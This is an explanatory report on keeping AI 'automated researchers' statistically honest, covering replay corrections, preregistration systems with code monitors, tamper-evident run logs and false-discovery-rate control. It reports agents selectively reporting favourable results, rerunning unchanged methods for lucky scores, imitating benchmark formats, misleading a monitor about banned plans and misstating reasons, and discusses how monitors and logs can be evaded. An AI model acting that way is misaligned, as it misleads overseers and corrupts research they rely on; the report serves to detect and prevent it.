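In one application, GPT-6-Luna looked for a compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. It ran the same regression on six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate (p = 0.0123). It wrote in its log that the extra regressions were a check on breadth and that the results were not driving its decision. The replays suggest that the results did influence it, because the agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 subsamples where the result was at least as favourable, and in 32 of 500 where it was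 less favourable. With these rates (a₁ = 0.158 and a₀ = 0.064), the formula gives a corrected p-value of about 0.03, which is 2.4 times the original and still significant.

Selection was much stronger in the employment data with no effects. In replays, agents chose the original analysis 10.1% of the time when it looked favourable and 0.31% when it didn't. Correcting for this selection would raise a reported p-value of 0.01 to about 0.25.

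The correction can also show that an agent did not choose its analysis based on the result. In the minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis in about 90% of replays regardless of how favourable it looked, so its p-value needed no adjustment. The model usually declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result, although the prompt asked it to. But it reported false effects in 74% of the employment datasets, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

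### Accuracy, cost and assumptions

After correction, GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate fell from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated data and from 97% to 5.9% on the data from published experiments. With about 100 datasets in each case, the true corrected rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. The method also did well when Gunsilius and colleagues told the agents exactly how to select results, so that the right answer was known. For the most selective rule, replay raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.366, close to the exact corrected value of 0.350.

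The main drawback is the number of replays required. The 5.1% figure took 640 replays for each finding, and the minimum-wage study took about 3,000. Choosing an analysis sometimes took an agent 157,000 times as long as running the resulting code. For 19 of the 99 usable simulated datasets, the agent never chose the original analysis again in any replay, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correction and counted the finding as not significant.

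Replay also finds fewer real effects than a planned test. When the programme really raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a planned test detected the effect 79% of the time, while the replay correction confirmed the agent's finding 49% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. This comparison favours planning because it assumes that the researcher had picked employment from the nine outcomes.

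The mathematics depends on several assumptions:

- The user wrote the prompt without looking at the data and didn't change it afterwards.
- The agent's test would be valid if someone had planned it.
- The agent chooses the same analysis often enough to measure, and its preference for favourable results is at least as strong on small samples as on the full data.
- The agent describes its analysis accurately, and whoever compares the descriptions judges correctly whether two of them match.
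- The researchers can draw independent units, such as people or whole countries. The method doesn't yet cover time series.

The assumption about sample size is the hardest to check. An agent might respond to a small effect in the full data that it would miss in a tenth of the data. The correction would then be wrong, and running more replays would not fix it, because they only make the estimate more precise.

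### Replay and preregistration

Replay lets a researcher have an agent search for effects nobody expected, which a detailed plan rules out, and still get a usable p-value. Preregistration takes far fewer resources and has more statistical power when the researcher already knows which question to ask.

But replay can correct only for the agent's choices. If a user reads the first answer, asks the agent to try another outcome and then changes the exclusions, the user's choices also depend on the data, and they can't be replayed. The same problem arises when someone tries several prompts and publishes one result.

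Researchers could combine the two methods by registering the prompt, the exact model, its settings and the number of runs before the agent sees any data, and promising to report every run. The agent could then search freely, and the replays would correct for its search. The researchers would need to finish the replays before the developer changed or withdrew the model.

### What this means for safety experiments

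Most of these results come from social-science data and from tasks with many outcomes to choose from. An agent that runs one fixed benchmark has less room to search. An agent that designs its own safety experiment has more, because it can also change the prompts, replace the judge and generate new data until something looks interesting. The agents in the employment experiment had to work with the dataset they were given, so 54% to 98% isn't necessarily an upper limit. (Agents doing alignment research have also cheated in other ways, which raises the separate problem of enforcing a plan.)

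For many safety experiments, it would be simpler to register the agent's code and decision rule and run them once on newly generated dialogues. This requires one more experiment instead of hundreds of replays.

Replay is more useful for data that nobody can collect again, such as records of real incidents or the outputs of a model that its developer has withdrawn. It would work less well for experiments with few independent units. The researchers in the honesty experiment trained 40 copies of a model, so a subsample of a tenth would contain only four. Gunsilius and colleagues had only 46 countries, so they used 16 at a time, but the theory fits larger subsamples less well.

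These experiments mostly measured how readily agents claim an effect, but a company testing its own model usually hopes to find none. If the company asked an agent for the most convincing evidence of safety, the agent could search for prompts and measures that show no deception. Correcting the p-value of a claimed effect wouldn't help, because the misleading claim would be that there was no effect. The company would still have to register its scenarios, attempts and threshold in advance.

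## How could preregistration be enforced on automated researchers?

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports experiments with little human direction. It can write a plan in seconds and then ignore it, so a registry that only stores plans would do little to enforce them. Anthropic has built a system that makes agents commit to part of each experiment before they see the result. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 used this system to look for training methods that make small open models safer.

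### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method went through the same steps:

1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and the scores of methods already tried, then picks a new method.
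2. It writes a "mini-paper" describing the method, the reasons for trying it, the data and the training settings, with no results. The system freezes this text under a fixed identifier.
3. One monitor reads the code and looks for banned shortcuts, such as training on test questions. Another compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if they differ in any important way.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes. The approval covers only the exact code that the monitors read, so any edit needs a new approval.
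5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and refuses if the code has no approval. The agent gets overall scores but never sees a test question.
6. The system posts the result with the original mini-paper, word for word.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. The best closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (exploiting flawed measures of success) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. There is better evidence from benchmarks the agents never saw, where the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. In two cases, though, the hidden questions came from another part of a benchmark that the agents were already trying to improve on. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

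The evaluator had a fixed but lenient rule for rejecting methods that damaged a model's general abilities. A drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points to count. In all ten cases, the reported method made the model worse at following instructions, by up to 12 points, but still passed.

After each search, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it had made training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases involved more than one kind. One lucky rerun reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the 39 became a reported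 method.

Rerunning a method and keeping the best score is a simple form of p-hacking. If chance moves a model's score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the best of five runs will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Readers can't detect this from the frozen mini-paper, because it describes the fifth run as accurately as the first. There may also have been more than 39 cheating attempts, since that number includes only those the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

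### A method without a prediction

The mini-papers don't have to predict a result. The instructions call for a neutral abstract that briefly explains why the method should work, with "no claimed outcome". In the sample mini-paper, the agent expects that training a model to keep its position under pressure will carry over to new questions. But it gives no effect size and names no result that would count against the idea, so closing 5% of the gap would fit as well as closing 60%.

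The system therefore registers a method and leaves the hypothesis open. The measure isn't open, because the evaluator scores every method for a given failure on the same benchmarks with the same formula. This is enough to find out which methods score well, but it doesn't test the agent's explanation of why they do. The sample mini-paper argues that earlier training only gave the model good answers to copy, while the new method also makes it less likely to cave in. A high score doesn't show that this difference mattered. To test it, the agent could have registered something like this:

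| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Training against the caving answers reduces sycophancy more than training on the good answers alone. |
| Comparison | The same questions and good answers, without the caving answers. |
| Runs | Five random seeds for each version. We will report the averages. |
| Prediction | The full method will close at least 10 percentage points more of the gap. |
| Probability | 65% |
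| Counts against the hypothesis | A difference of less than 3 points. |

Predictions like this would also show whether an agent understands its field. If it gave a probability of 65% to each of 200 predictions, about 130 should come true. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to estimate whether a method will work before anyone spends computing time on it. A large set of registered predictions with their results would be good training data for such a forecaster.

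### The parts of a stronger scheme

Anthropic's system contains several of the parts that a stricter scheme would need. Each prevents a particular kind of dishonesty and leaves others possible.

| Part | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the plan | The plan is the same as when someone recorded the hash | When the agent wrote it |
| Timestamp from an outside party | The plan existed by a certain time | Whether the agent already knew the result |
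| Append-only log of runs | Nobody has changed or removed a recorded run | Runs made outside the logged system |
| Execution of registered code only | The approved code is the code that ran | Whether the code is a good test |
| Sealed test set | The agent could not study the questions | Whether the questions measure the right thing |
| Comparison of plan, log and report | The report follows the plan and includes every logged run | Whether the plan was sensible |

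**Hash and timestamp.** A hash (the short code used in sealed registration) would be valid even if the agent had run the experiment first and written the plan to fit the result. To establish the date, the agent's system can send the hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. An outside clock is necessary because an agent's own records can be wrong. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports that in three of five autonomous studies the agent misread a message and extended its own deadline, by up to 260 seconds. Even a correct timestamp doesn't rule out earlier runs that nobody logged.

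**Log of every run.** *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) proposes that researchers be required to prove that the numbers in a paper came from a real computation. "Nonrepudiable" means that the researcher can't later alter or deny the record. In the paper's system, K-Veritas, the researcher starts an experiment through a small program that records the code, printed results and hardware activity. It sends a hash of the record to an outside service, which signs it with a key the researcher never holds. For example, a paper that claims hours of training on a graphics processor (GPU) should come with a record of a busy GPU.

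For agents, K-Veritas links the log entries in a chain:

ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁).

Here eⱼ is entry j, ℓⱼ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means joining the two. Each hash therefore depends on everything before it. If someone deletes the 40th of 100 entries, every later hash changes, so the last one no longer matches the copy the outside service signed.

A chain protects only the entries recorded in it. Keita and Homan require the software to commit each entry before the action it describes can take effect, since an agent that is only told to keep a log can skip an entry. Complete recording is hard. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a similar system that recorded every expected call to a model or standard tool, but captured only about 65% of all the evidence that ten test scenarios should have produced. The system also doesn't record a model's internal reasoning. Anyone who holds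 its signing key can sign a false record, and no later check would detect this.

Failed runs have to stay in the log. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and crashes on 20 of the others, removing the crashed runs raises its success rate from 60% to 75%. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) keeps a record of every attempted trial for this reason. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study that AI agents helped to carry out, created each record before the run began, so nobody could erase a run by switching off the machine halfway through. It allowed repeats only after equipment or software failures, never because a result looked wrong.

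Keita and Homan's service counts every run that researchers start through its program and reports how many they kept, but it can't count runs made elsewhere. Comparing the log with the computing bill would be a partial check. Training 1,601 methods for half an hour each takes about 800 GPU-hours, so a bill for 1,200 hours would leave about 400 unexplained. An agent with full control of its machine could also send the recorder false information, so the recorder should run where the agent can't change it.

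Anthropic's approval rule allows only registered code to run, which stops an agent from showing the monitors one program and running another. It didn't stop the 26 reruns, because the code hadn't changed. A stricter system could permit a fixed number of runs and report their average. An agent might then change one irrelevant line and register the code as a new method, so a monitor would also have to look for near copies.

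Anthropic's system sealed the hidden test data by giving ownership of it to a separate user account and having the operating system block the agents from reading it. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* describes a weaker arrangement, in which the answers were left out of the agent's workspace but its commands ran on a shared machine. The researchers logged its tool use so they could check whether it had looked outside the workspace.

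Agents can also learn about a test from repeated scores, even if they never see a question. After 150 attempts, they have learned a good deal about what raises the score. A final test should therefore give its result only once. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further, so their final test was a separate set of audits in which another AI invented conversations meant to provoke the bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every case.

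One way to enforce preregistration is to compare the agent's plan, log and report. *FARS* (2026), which describes a fully automated research system, warns that agents may change the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. This is hard to detect if the same agent runs the experiment and reports on it. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), finds that good tools exist for recording runs, but that agents rarely check their reports against those records. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that even a full log isn't enough unless each claim is linked to its evidence.

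One of Fujimura's studies shows what such a check can catch. The agent was testing whether a type of satellite data helps match similar wetlands. It planned a control with scrambled data and wrote a rule for deciding when to credit the real data with an improvement. The scrambled data changed the results about as much as the real data, but the abstract of the agent's draft reported the improvement without applying the rule. An AI reviewer from another company had access to the plans and records and caught the omission. The agent then changed its conclusion to say that the benefit of the data had not been established.

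An ordinary program can check numbers such as sample sizes and thresholds if the plan lists them in fixed fields, but comparing written descriptions takes a language model or a person. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) describe a program of the kind mentioned earlier, which sets quotations from a plan and a paper side by side. The program asks a language model about each feature separately so that a mistake in one answer doesn't influence the next. They are still evaluating how well it works. The need is clear from a survey they cite, in which only 34% of medical journal reviewers had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years.

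### Decision records

A log of runs starts too late to show why an agent chose an experiment. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record of these choices as they work so that others can check them.

In Fujimura's project, the agents chose their own research questions, but small changes to their instructions seemed to have a large effect on those questions. After Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about such problems, compared with none in the previous run. Other instructions changed at the same time. In the five final studies, the agents wrote 77 candidate questions and recorded why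 they dropped the rest after making their choices. They also recorded whether they accepted each criticism from another model.

For the invented honesty experiment used in earlier sections, a decision record might look like this:

| Choice | Who proposed it | Alternatives | Reason | Results already seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study customer service | The user, in the first prompt | None | The company uses the model for this | None |
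| Measure false statements | The agent | All misleading answers | Judges agree on these more often | 40 pilot dialogues |
| Drop the third system prompt | The agent | Keep all three | It produced many unreadable answers | Lying rates for all three prompts |

The last row is worrying because the agent dropped a prompt after seeing how often the model lied with each one. The reason it gave may still be genuine. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose this kind of pilot work from memory, whereas a decision record would capture it at the time. However, an agent can write a plausible reason for a choice it made because of the results, so the last column is more useful if the software fills it in from the log.

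### Who should run the registry?

An AI company that runs its own registry would hold the signing key, so it could produce false records about its own models. Keita and Homan want an independent non-profit organisation to maintain the standard, free of restrictive financial ties to any laboratory, company or university. Eventually, several bodies would be able to sign records, so that no single body could decide which results count.

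Under Keita and Homan's plan, conferences would first make signed records optional, then expect them, and finally require them. They think this would take three to eight years. In response to the worry about central power, they say that a record should only inform reviewers and that a paper without one could still be accepted. This seems inconsistent with the last phase, in which conferences could reject such papers without review.

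Conferences have little influence over a company that tests its own model and never submits a paper. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer would probably have to demand registration, as journals did in medicine.

Existing registries would struggle with the number of plans. Twenty-five studies the size of Anthropic's would produce about 40,000 plans, roughly as many as AsPredicted collected in its first six years. But proof that the plans existed takes little storage. A registry can combine the hashes of 1,601 plans in pairs and repeat this with the results until a single hash is left to timestamp. Anyone with a particular plan and about 11 other hashes can later prove that the plan was in the batch.

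The registry should list plans under the organisation responsible, because a company can create a new agent at any time. The plans should also bind the people in charge. For example, Fujimura registered five studies and excluded an earlier pilot. After seeing the results of three of the five, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and cancelled the last study. The paper reports this as a deviation, which readers can recognise only because the original plan exists.

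### Secret and hazardous work

Companies can keep their plans secret through sealed registration. For companies that can't disclose much about their equipment, Keita and Homan propose a minimal record with the final measurements, times, software versions and random seeds. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system can remove passwords and similar secrets from a record and add a signed statement that it has done so. In a test, it removed all 14 types of planted secret and did not remove any of the nine harmless decoys.

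Someone outsiders trust still has to read the full plan. The confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed could do this. RegCheck can run entirely on a reviewer's own computer, so comparing the plan with the report needn't expose the contents.

A registry could also publish counts. If a company registers 500 sealed safety tests in a year and reports 20, the public learns that 480 are unreported without learning what they were. Some will be unfinished or too dangerous to describe. The panel could sort the unreported tests into broad groups and say how many had unfavourable results. This would probably reveal little about a particular hazard, although a sudden rise in, say, sealed biology tests might be informative.

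### Can AI reviewers judge the plans?

People can't carefully read thousands of plans, but AI reviewers can do so cheaply. In Fujimura's studies, a critique of five proposed questions cost about $2, so 1,601 critiques would cost about $3,200. The critiques never changed which question the agent chose, but they changed the comparison or the measure in every study. In one case, the critique showed that a planned finding was mathematically guaranteed.

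It is less clear that AI reviewers can tell which studies are worth doing, a judgement that registered reports depend on. Two AI reviewers from different companies scored Fujimura's five finished papers on a ten-point scale, averaging 5.4 and 4.1. They disagreed most about a paper on weather forecasts. One reviewer asked for minor revisions both times it read the paper, while the other recommended rejection once and major revisions once.

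AI reviewers may do better at finding specific faults, which could reduce the work for people. Suppose 5% of 1,601 plans have a serious flaw, and an AI reviewer flags 90% of the flawed plans and 5% of the sound ones. It would send about 148 plans to people, roughly half of them flawed, and miss eight flawed plans. The organisers wouldn't know these rates in advance. If they checked 100 of the unflagged plans at random and found no flaws, up to about 3% of the unflagged plans could still be flawed. They would learn more by planting plans with known faults and counting how many the reviewer catches.

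Anthropic's first monitor used the same model as the agents whose code it judged, so the two might share blind spots. The eight attempts to mislead a reviewer also show that agents sometimes write descriptions to get approval. Using a reviewer from another company, as Fujimura did, should help with shared blind spots, but a persuasive description might fool it too. The reviewer should read the code and logs as well as the agent's account of them.

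### The cost to exploration

Writing a plan takes an agent very little time, and Anthropic's agents wrote one for each of the about 160 methods they tried per failure. Strict rules about how to run experiments can slow research more. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent records one hypothesis in a fixed template, runs one experiment and waits for the result before proposing the next. This makes each outcome easy to interpret, but the research takes longer.

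Reviewers could also narrow the search by approving only familiar ideas. Anthropic's agents already tended to copy one another and the literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. But a review of plans can also favor new ideas. In two extra searches, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. The winning methods scored at least as well on the visible benchmarks as those from ordinary searches. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

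The compromise suggested earlier for laboratory biology, exploring freely and registering only the key experiments, would also work for agents if the system logged every run automatically. Fujimura's agents did something similar when they labelled each claim in their final papers, marking 54 of the 83 as exploratory. Registering only the key experiments could save a lot of compute. The registered test of the sycophancy method described above needs ten training runs, or about five GPU-hours. Testing all 1,601 methods this way would take about 8,000 GPU-hours, while testing only the best method for each of the ten failures would take about 50.

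## How can errors be controlled across thousands of registered hypotheses?

Suppose automated researchers register 10,000 hypotheses, follow every plan exactly and report every result. If 2% of the hypotheses are true, and each test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, they will detect 160 of the 200 true effects and get 490 false positives from the other 9,800 hypotheses. About 75% of their positive results (490 of 650) will be false.

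Registration tells readers how many tests there were, but someone still has to correct for them or collect more data.

### Retesting and correcting

The simplest remedy is to retest all 650 positive findings on fresh data, with the same threshold and power. About 128 true findings and 25 false ones will remain, so the share of false findings falls to 16%. This adds only 650 tests to the original 10,000.

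The alternative is to apply a stricter threshold to the original data. With the Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.000005. This keeps the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false positive among all the tests, at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead:

1. Choose the highest acceptable false discovery rate, q.
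2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is no more than kq/m.
4. Report the k findings with the smallest p-values.

With 10,000 tests and q at 10%, a lone finding needs a p-value of 0.00001 or less, but the 50th smallest p-value only has to be 0.0005 or less. The procedure is more lenient when there are many strong findings because a few errors then make up a smaller share of the list.

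The table shows what each approach would achieve on average in the example, if all the true effects are the same size.

| Approach | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test once at 5% | 160 | 490 | 75% |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 8 | Almost always 0 | Under 1% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 52 | 6 | 10% |
| Test once, then retest the positives at 5% | 128 | 25 | 16% |
| Test once, then apply Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% to the retests | 107 | 9 | 8% |

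Retesting hypotheses on new data keeps far more of the true findings than setting a stricter significance threshold, because it adds evidence instead of only discarding weak results. AI researchers can often generate new data cheaply, so they should usually do both.

### Choosing a winner

Similarly, an agent that tries many methods and reports the best one can mistake chance for improvement. Suppose it tries 150 useless training methods, and each measured improvement has a standard error of 3 points. The largest measured improvement will average about 2.6 standard errors, or roughly 8 points. An improvement of that size would have a p-value below 0.01 if it were analyzed as though only one method had been tested.

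The winner's score is also too high when some of the methods work. If their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner will score about 11 points above the average method, and only about half of that lead will be real. Registering every method in advance doesn't remove this bias, because the bias comes from choosing the winner by its results. The winner needs one more test on data that wasn't used to choose it, which is why Chen and colleagues ran separate audits of their automated alignment researchers' best methods.

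### Error budgets for hypotheses that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but an automated researcher may keep proposing hypotheses for months. Online methods produce a decision on each hypothesis as it arrives, even when the total number is unknown.

The best-known early method is alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine developed. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) describes it as a budget that researchers spend on tests and top up with discoveries. In one version, the budget starts at 0.05. A negative result at level *a* subtracts *a*/(1 − *a*), and a positive result adds 0.05. Researchers can choose any level whose possible deduction is within the remaining budget. At a level of 0.01, the starting budget would cover four negative results in a row, after which they would have to use a stricter level. One discovery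 would add enough to cover about five more negative results at 0.01.

This version guarantees that the expected number of false discoveries, divided by one more than the expected total number of discoveries, is at most 5%. This is slightly different from controlling the false discovery rate, and *SAFFRON* (2018) points out that the original method isn't proven to do that. Two later methods, LORD and SAFFRON, do control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent. LORD sets each test's level according to the budget and how long ago the last discoveries came. SAFFRON conserves the budget by deducting nothing for a test whose p-value falls below a generous cutoff, such as 0.5. According to *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), SAFFRON can find more effects when many hypotheses are true and the effects are strong. It would probably help less when only 2% are true.

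With any of these methods, researchers who test unlikely hypotheses first may have little of their error budget left for a promising one later. An agent could also exploit the budget by registering obviously true hypotheses to enlarge it, then using the extra to test wild guesses.

Researchers have started to apply online methods to AI. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON to keep a running list of confirmed side effects. With a few hundred judgements per hypothesis, the method can mostly detect only moderate or large differences, so an empty list wouldn't show that a change had no side effects. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes software that enforces an online correction, so the agent can't simply skip it.

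### E-values and POPPER

An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis as the amount returned by a $1 bet against it. The terms of the bet give no expected profit if the null hypothesis is true. Formally, an e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

Researchers can multiply the e-values from successive tests, provided that each has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given the earlier results. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10. Researchers can therefore stop testing as soon as it does, whereas stopping at the first significant p-value produces too many false positives.

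Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used e-values in POPPER, a system in which AI agents put a hypothesis through a series of tests:

1. One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis. It can see what kinds of data are available, but not the data.
2. A language model checks that the proposed test is relevant, and discards it if not.
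3. Another agent runs the test and obtains a p-value, p.
4. The system converts this into an e-value, κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, and multiplies the running total by it.
5. If the total reaches 1/α, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it runs another test, up to a set limit.

In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune protein. The published figures fit κ = 0.5, which makes each e-value 0.5/√p.

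| Test | p-value | E-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that affect the gene's activity | None (no result) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

With α at 10%, the total only had to reach 10. The failed third test seems to have counted as a p-value of 1, which is a cautious choice.

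On three sets of problems, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses and 58% to 64% of the true ones. These error rates depend on the agents running valid tests. Without the relevance check, POPPER accepted 30% or more of the false hypotheses in both sets of biology problems. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, it accepted 78% of them in one set. The most common cause of the failures that Huang and colleagues analysed was agents misreading p-values.

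POPPER also controls errors for only one hypothesis at a time. If it tested the 10,000 hypotheses from the start of this section with 60% power and a 10% error rate, it would accept 120 true ones and 980 false ones. Huang and colleagues left control of the false discovery rate to later work.

An e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can control errors across thousands of registered hypotheses. For K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of α, it finds the largest k for which the kth largest e-value is at least K/(kα), and accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, used it at Google DeepMind to check agents that look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. They estimated how many findings were false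 by repeating each one with 100 new queries. When agents relied on their own judgement, at least 40% of their findings were false. When the researchers reserved half of the queries for fresh tests and applied the correction, the share of false findings fell to around the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

The procedure loses some power because researchers have to set a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If they allow for 100 and test only 40, every threshold is 2.5 times as high as it needed to be. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which uses the number actually tested. In its main form, the agent that picks the next hypothesis sees only rough categories of evidence, not the target model's answers, so it can't tailor its search to those answers. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee. But a pattern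 that passes may still hold only for the kind of prompt the agents used.

### How a test set wears out

When researchers can't get fresh data, they often reuse a held-out test set, even though its scores stop being fair estimates once someone changes the model in response to them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who repeatedly checks results against the same held-out data. The data had 10,000 attributes and random labels, so no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training data and the held-out data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the held-out data. Each check revealed very little, but combining hundreds of small chance correlations inflated the score.

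Dwork and colleagues' solution is a reusable holdout, which puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst explores the training data freely and submits a query, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm calculates the answer on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some random noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the held-out data roughly agree.
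4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it answers no more queries.

In the simulation, with a threshold of 4 percentage points, this prevented the false improvement. But by the published formula, a mathematical guarantee of answering 150 queries to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take nearly six million held-out examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use.

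In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) presents the reusable holdout method as an alternative to preregistration, which he considers too restrictive for most modern data analysis. But according to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of queries a dataset can support grows exponentially with its size if the analyst fixes them all in advance. If each query depends on earlier answers, the number grows only in proportion to the dataset's size, or to the square of its size with a reusable holdout.

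A simpler way to protect a test set is to reveal only whether a new version beat the old one. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in REUSE, a system for agents that repeatedly modify an AI system. The test data can influence later proposals only through the list of past decisions, so REUSE divides its error budget among all the lists that could have occurred. If an agent has adopted two modifications in nine rounds, with eight candidates per round, there are 36 × 8² = 2,304 possible lists.

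Sun and colleagues tried this on a simple classification task, with 30 runs of 200 rounds and 2,000 test examples. Always adopting the best-scoring candidate led to 75 changes that brought no real improvement, nearly 20% of those adopted. REUSE and a Bonferroni correction adopted no such changes, but the final system improved by 7.0 percentage points with REUSE and only 2.4 with Bonferroni, because REUSE uses more of its budget in the early rounds. However, always adopting the best scorer also improved the system by 7.0 points, so the changes that brought no real improvement did little lasting harm.

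Reused validation data may also become unreliable more slowly in practice than the theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude-based agents develop models on eight datasets, some for several hundred rounds, and found that scores on the reused data stayed close to those on untouched data. The agents did just as well when they learned only whether each model was an improvement. They overfitted badly only when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs.

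The reused datasets in that study had at least 5,000 examples, while the safety benchmarks in Anthropic's study of automated researchers averaged about 200. With 5,000 examples and up to seven improvements in 50 attempts, the simplest guarantee is that the reported accuracy is within 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. With 200 examples, the margins would be five times as wide.

### Choices that no formula settles

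All these methods apply to a family of tests, so a laboratory has to decide which tests belong together. Suppose it tests 1,000 hypotheses about a model's writing style, of which 500 are true, and 1,000 about deception, of which 10 are true. If it applies Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% to all 2,000, with the same power as before, about 7% of the findings will be false overall. But the deception findings will include about 7 true ones and 18 false ones. The laboratory should therefore put hypotheses in the same family only if people will use the findings for the same decision, and register the families before testing.

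Correlation between hypotheses also makes errors harder to control. If an agent registers 20 wordings of one claim, a single fluke can produce 20 false findings. A 5% false discovery rate could then mean that the list of findings is entirely correct 95% of the time and entirely wrong 5% of the time. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends LORD and SAFFRON to positive correlation between neighbouring tests. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows any correlation is about ten times as strict as the standard one for 10,000 tests. The e-value version avoids this penalty but would still count 20 wordings of one claim as 20 discoveries, so researchers should group near-duplicates before they see the results.

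If five agents each keep their own family-wise error rate at 5%, the chance that at least one reports a false positive is about 23%. The error budget, like the registered plans, should therefore belong to the organisation, and someone who gains nothing from a positive result should divide it. That person can give more of it to plausible or important hypotheses, as long as they do so before the tests. They also need to decide how to treat p-values from an agent's free search. Those p-values would first need a correction like Gunsilius and colleagues' replay correction.

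The hardest choice is how to weigh a missed hazard against a false alarm. Suppose the 200 true hypotheses in the opening example are real hazards. Researchers using the Bonferroni correction would find 8 of them. If missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary check, researchers should follow up any warning with more than about a 1% chance of being real. Raising the significance threshold from 5% to 20% would then be worthwhile, because they would catch 187 hazards instead of 160, though with 1,960 false alarms instead of 490.

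A test of whether a system is safe should use the opposite null hypothesis, that the system is dangerous, so that it limits how often a dangerous system is declared safe. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulates a system that must be certified 24 times. Each time, the system has a 70% chance of being acceptable. Otherwise, in the harder scenario, its failure rate is right at the limit.

| How the error budget changes | Acceptable versions certified | Chance of at least one false certification |
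|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 21% | 1% |
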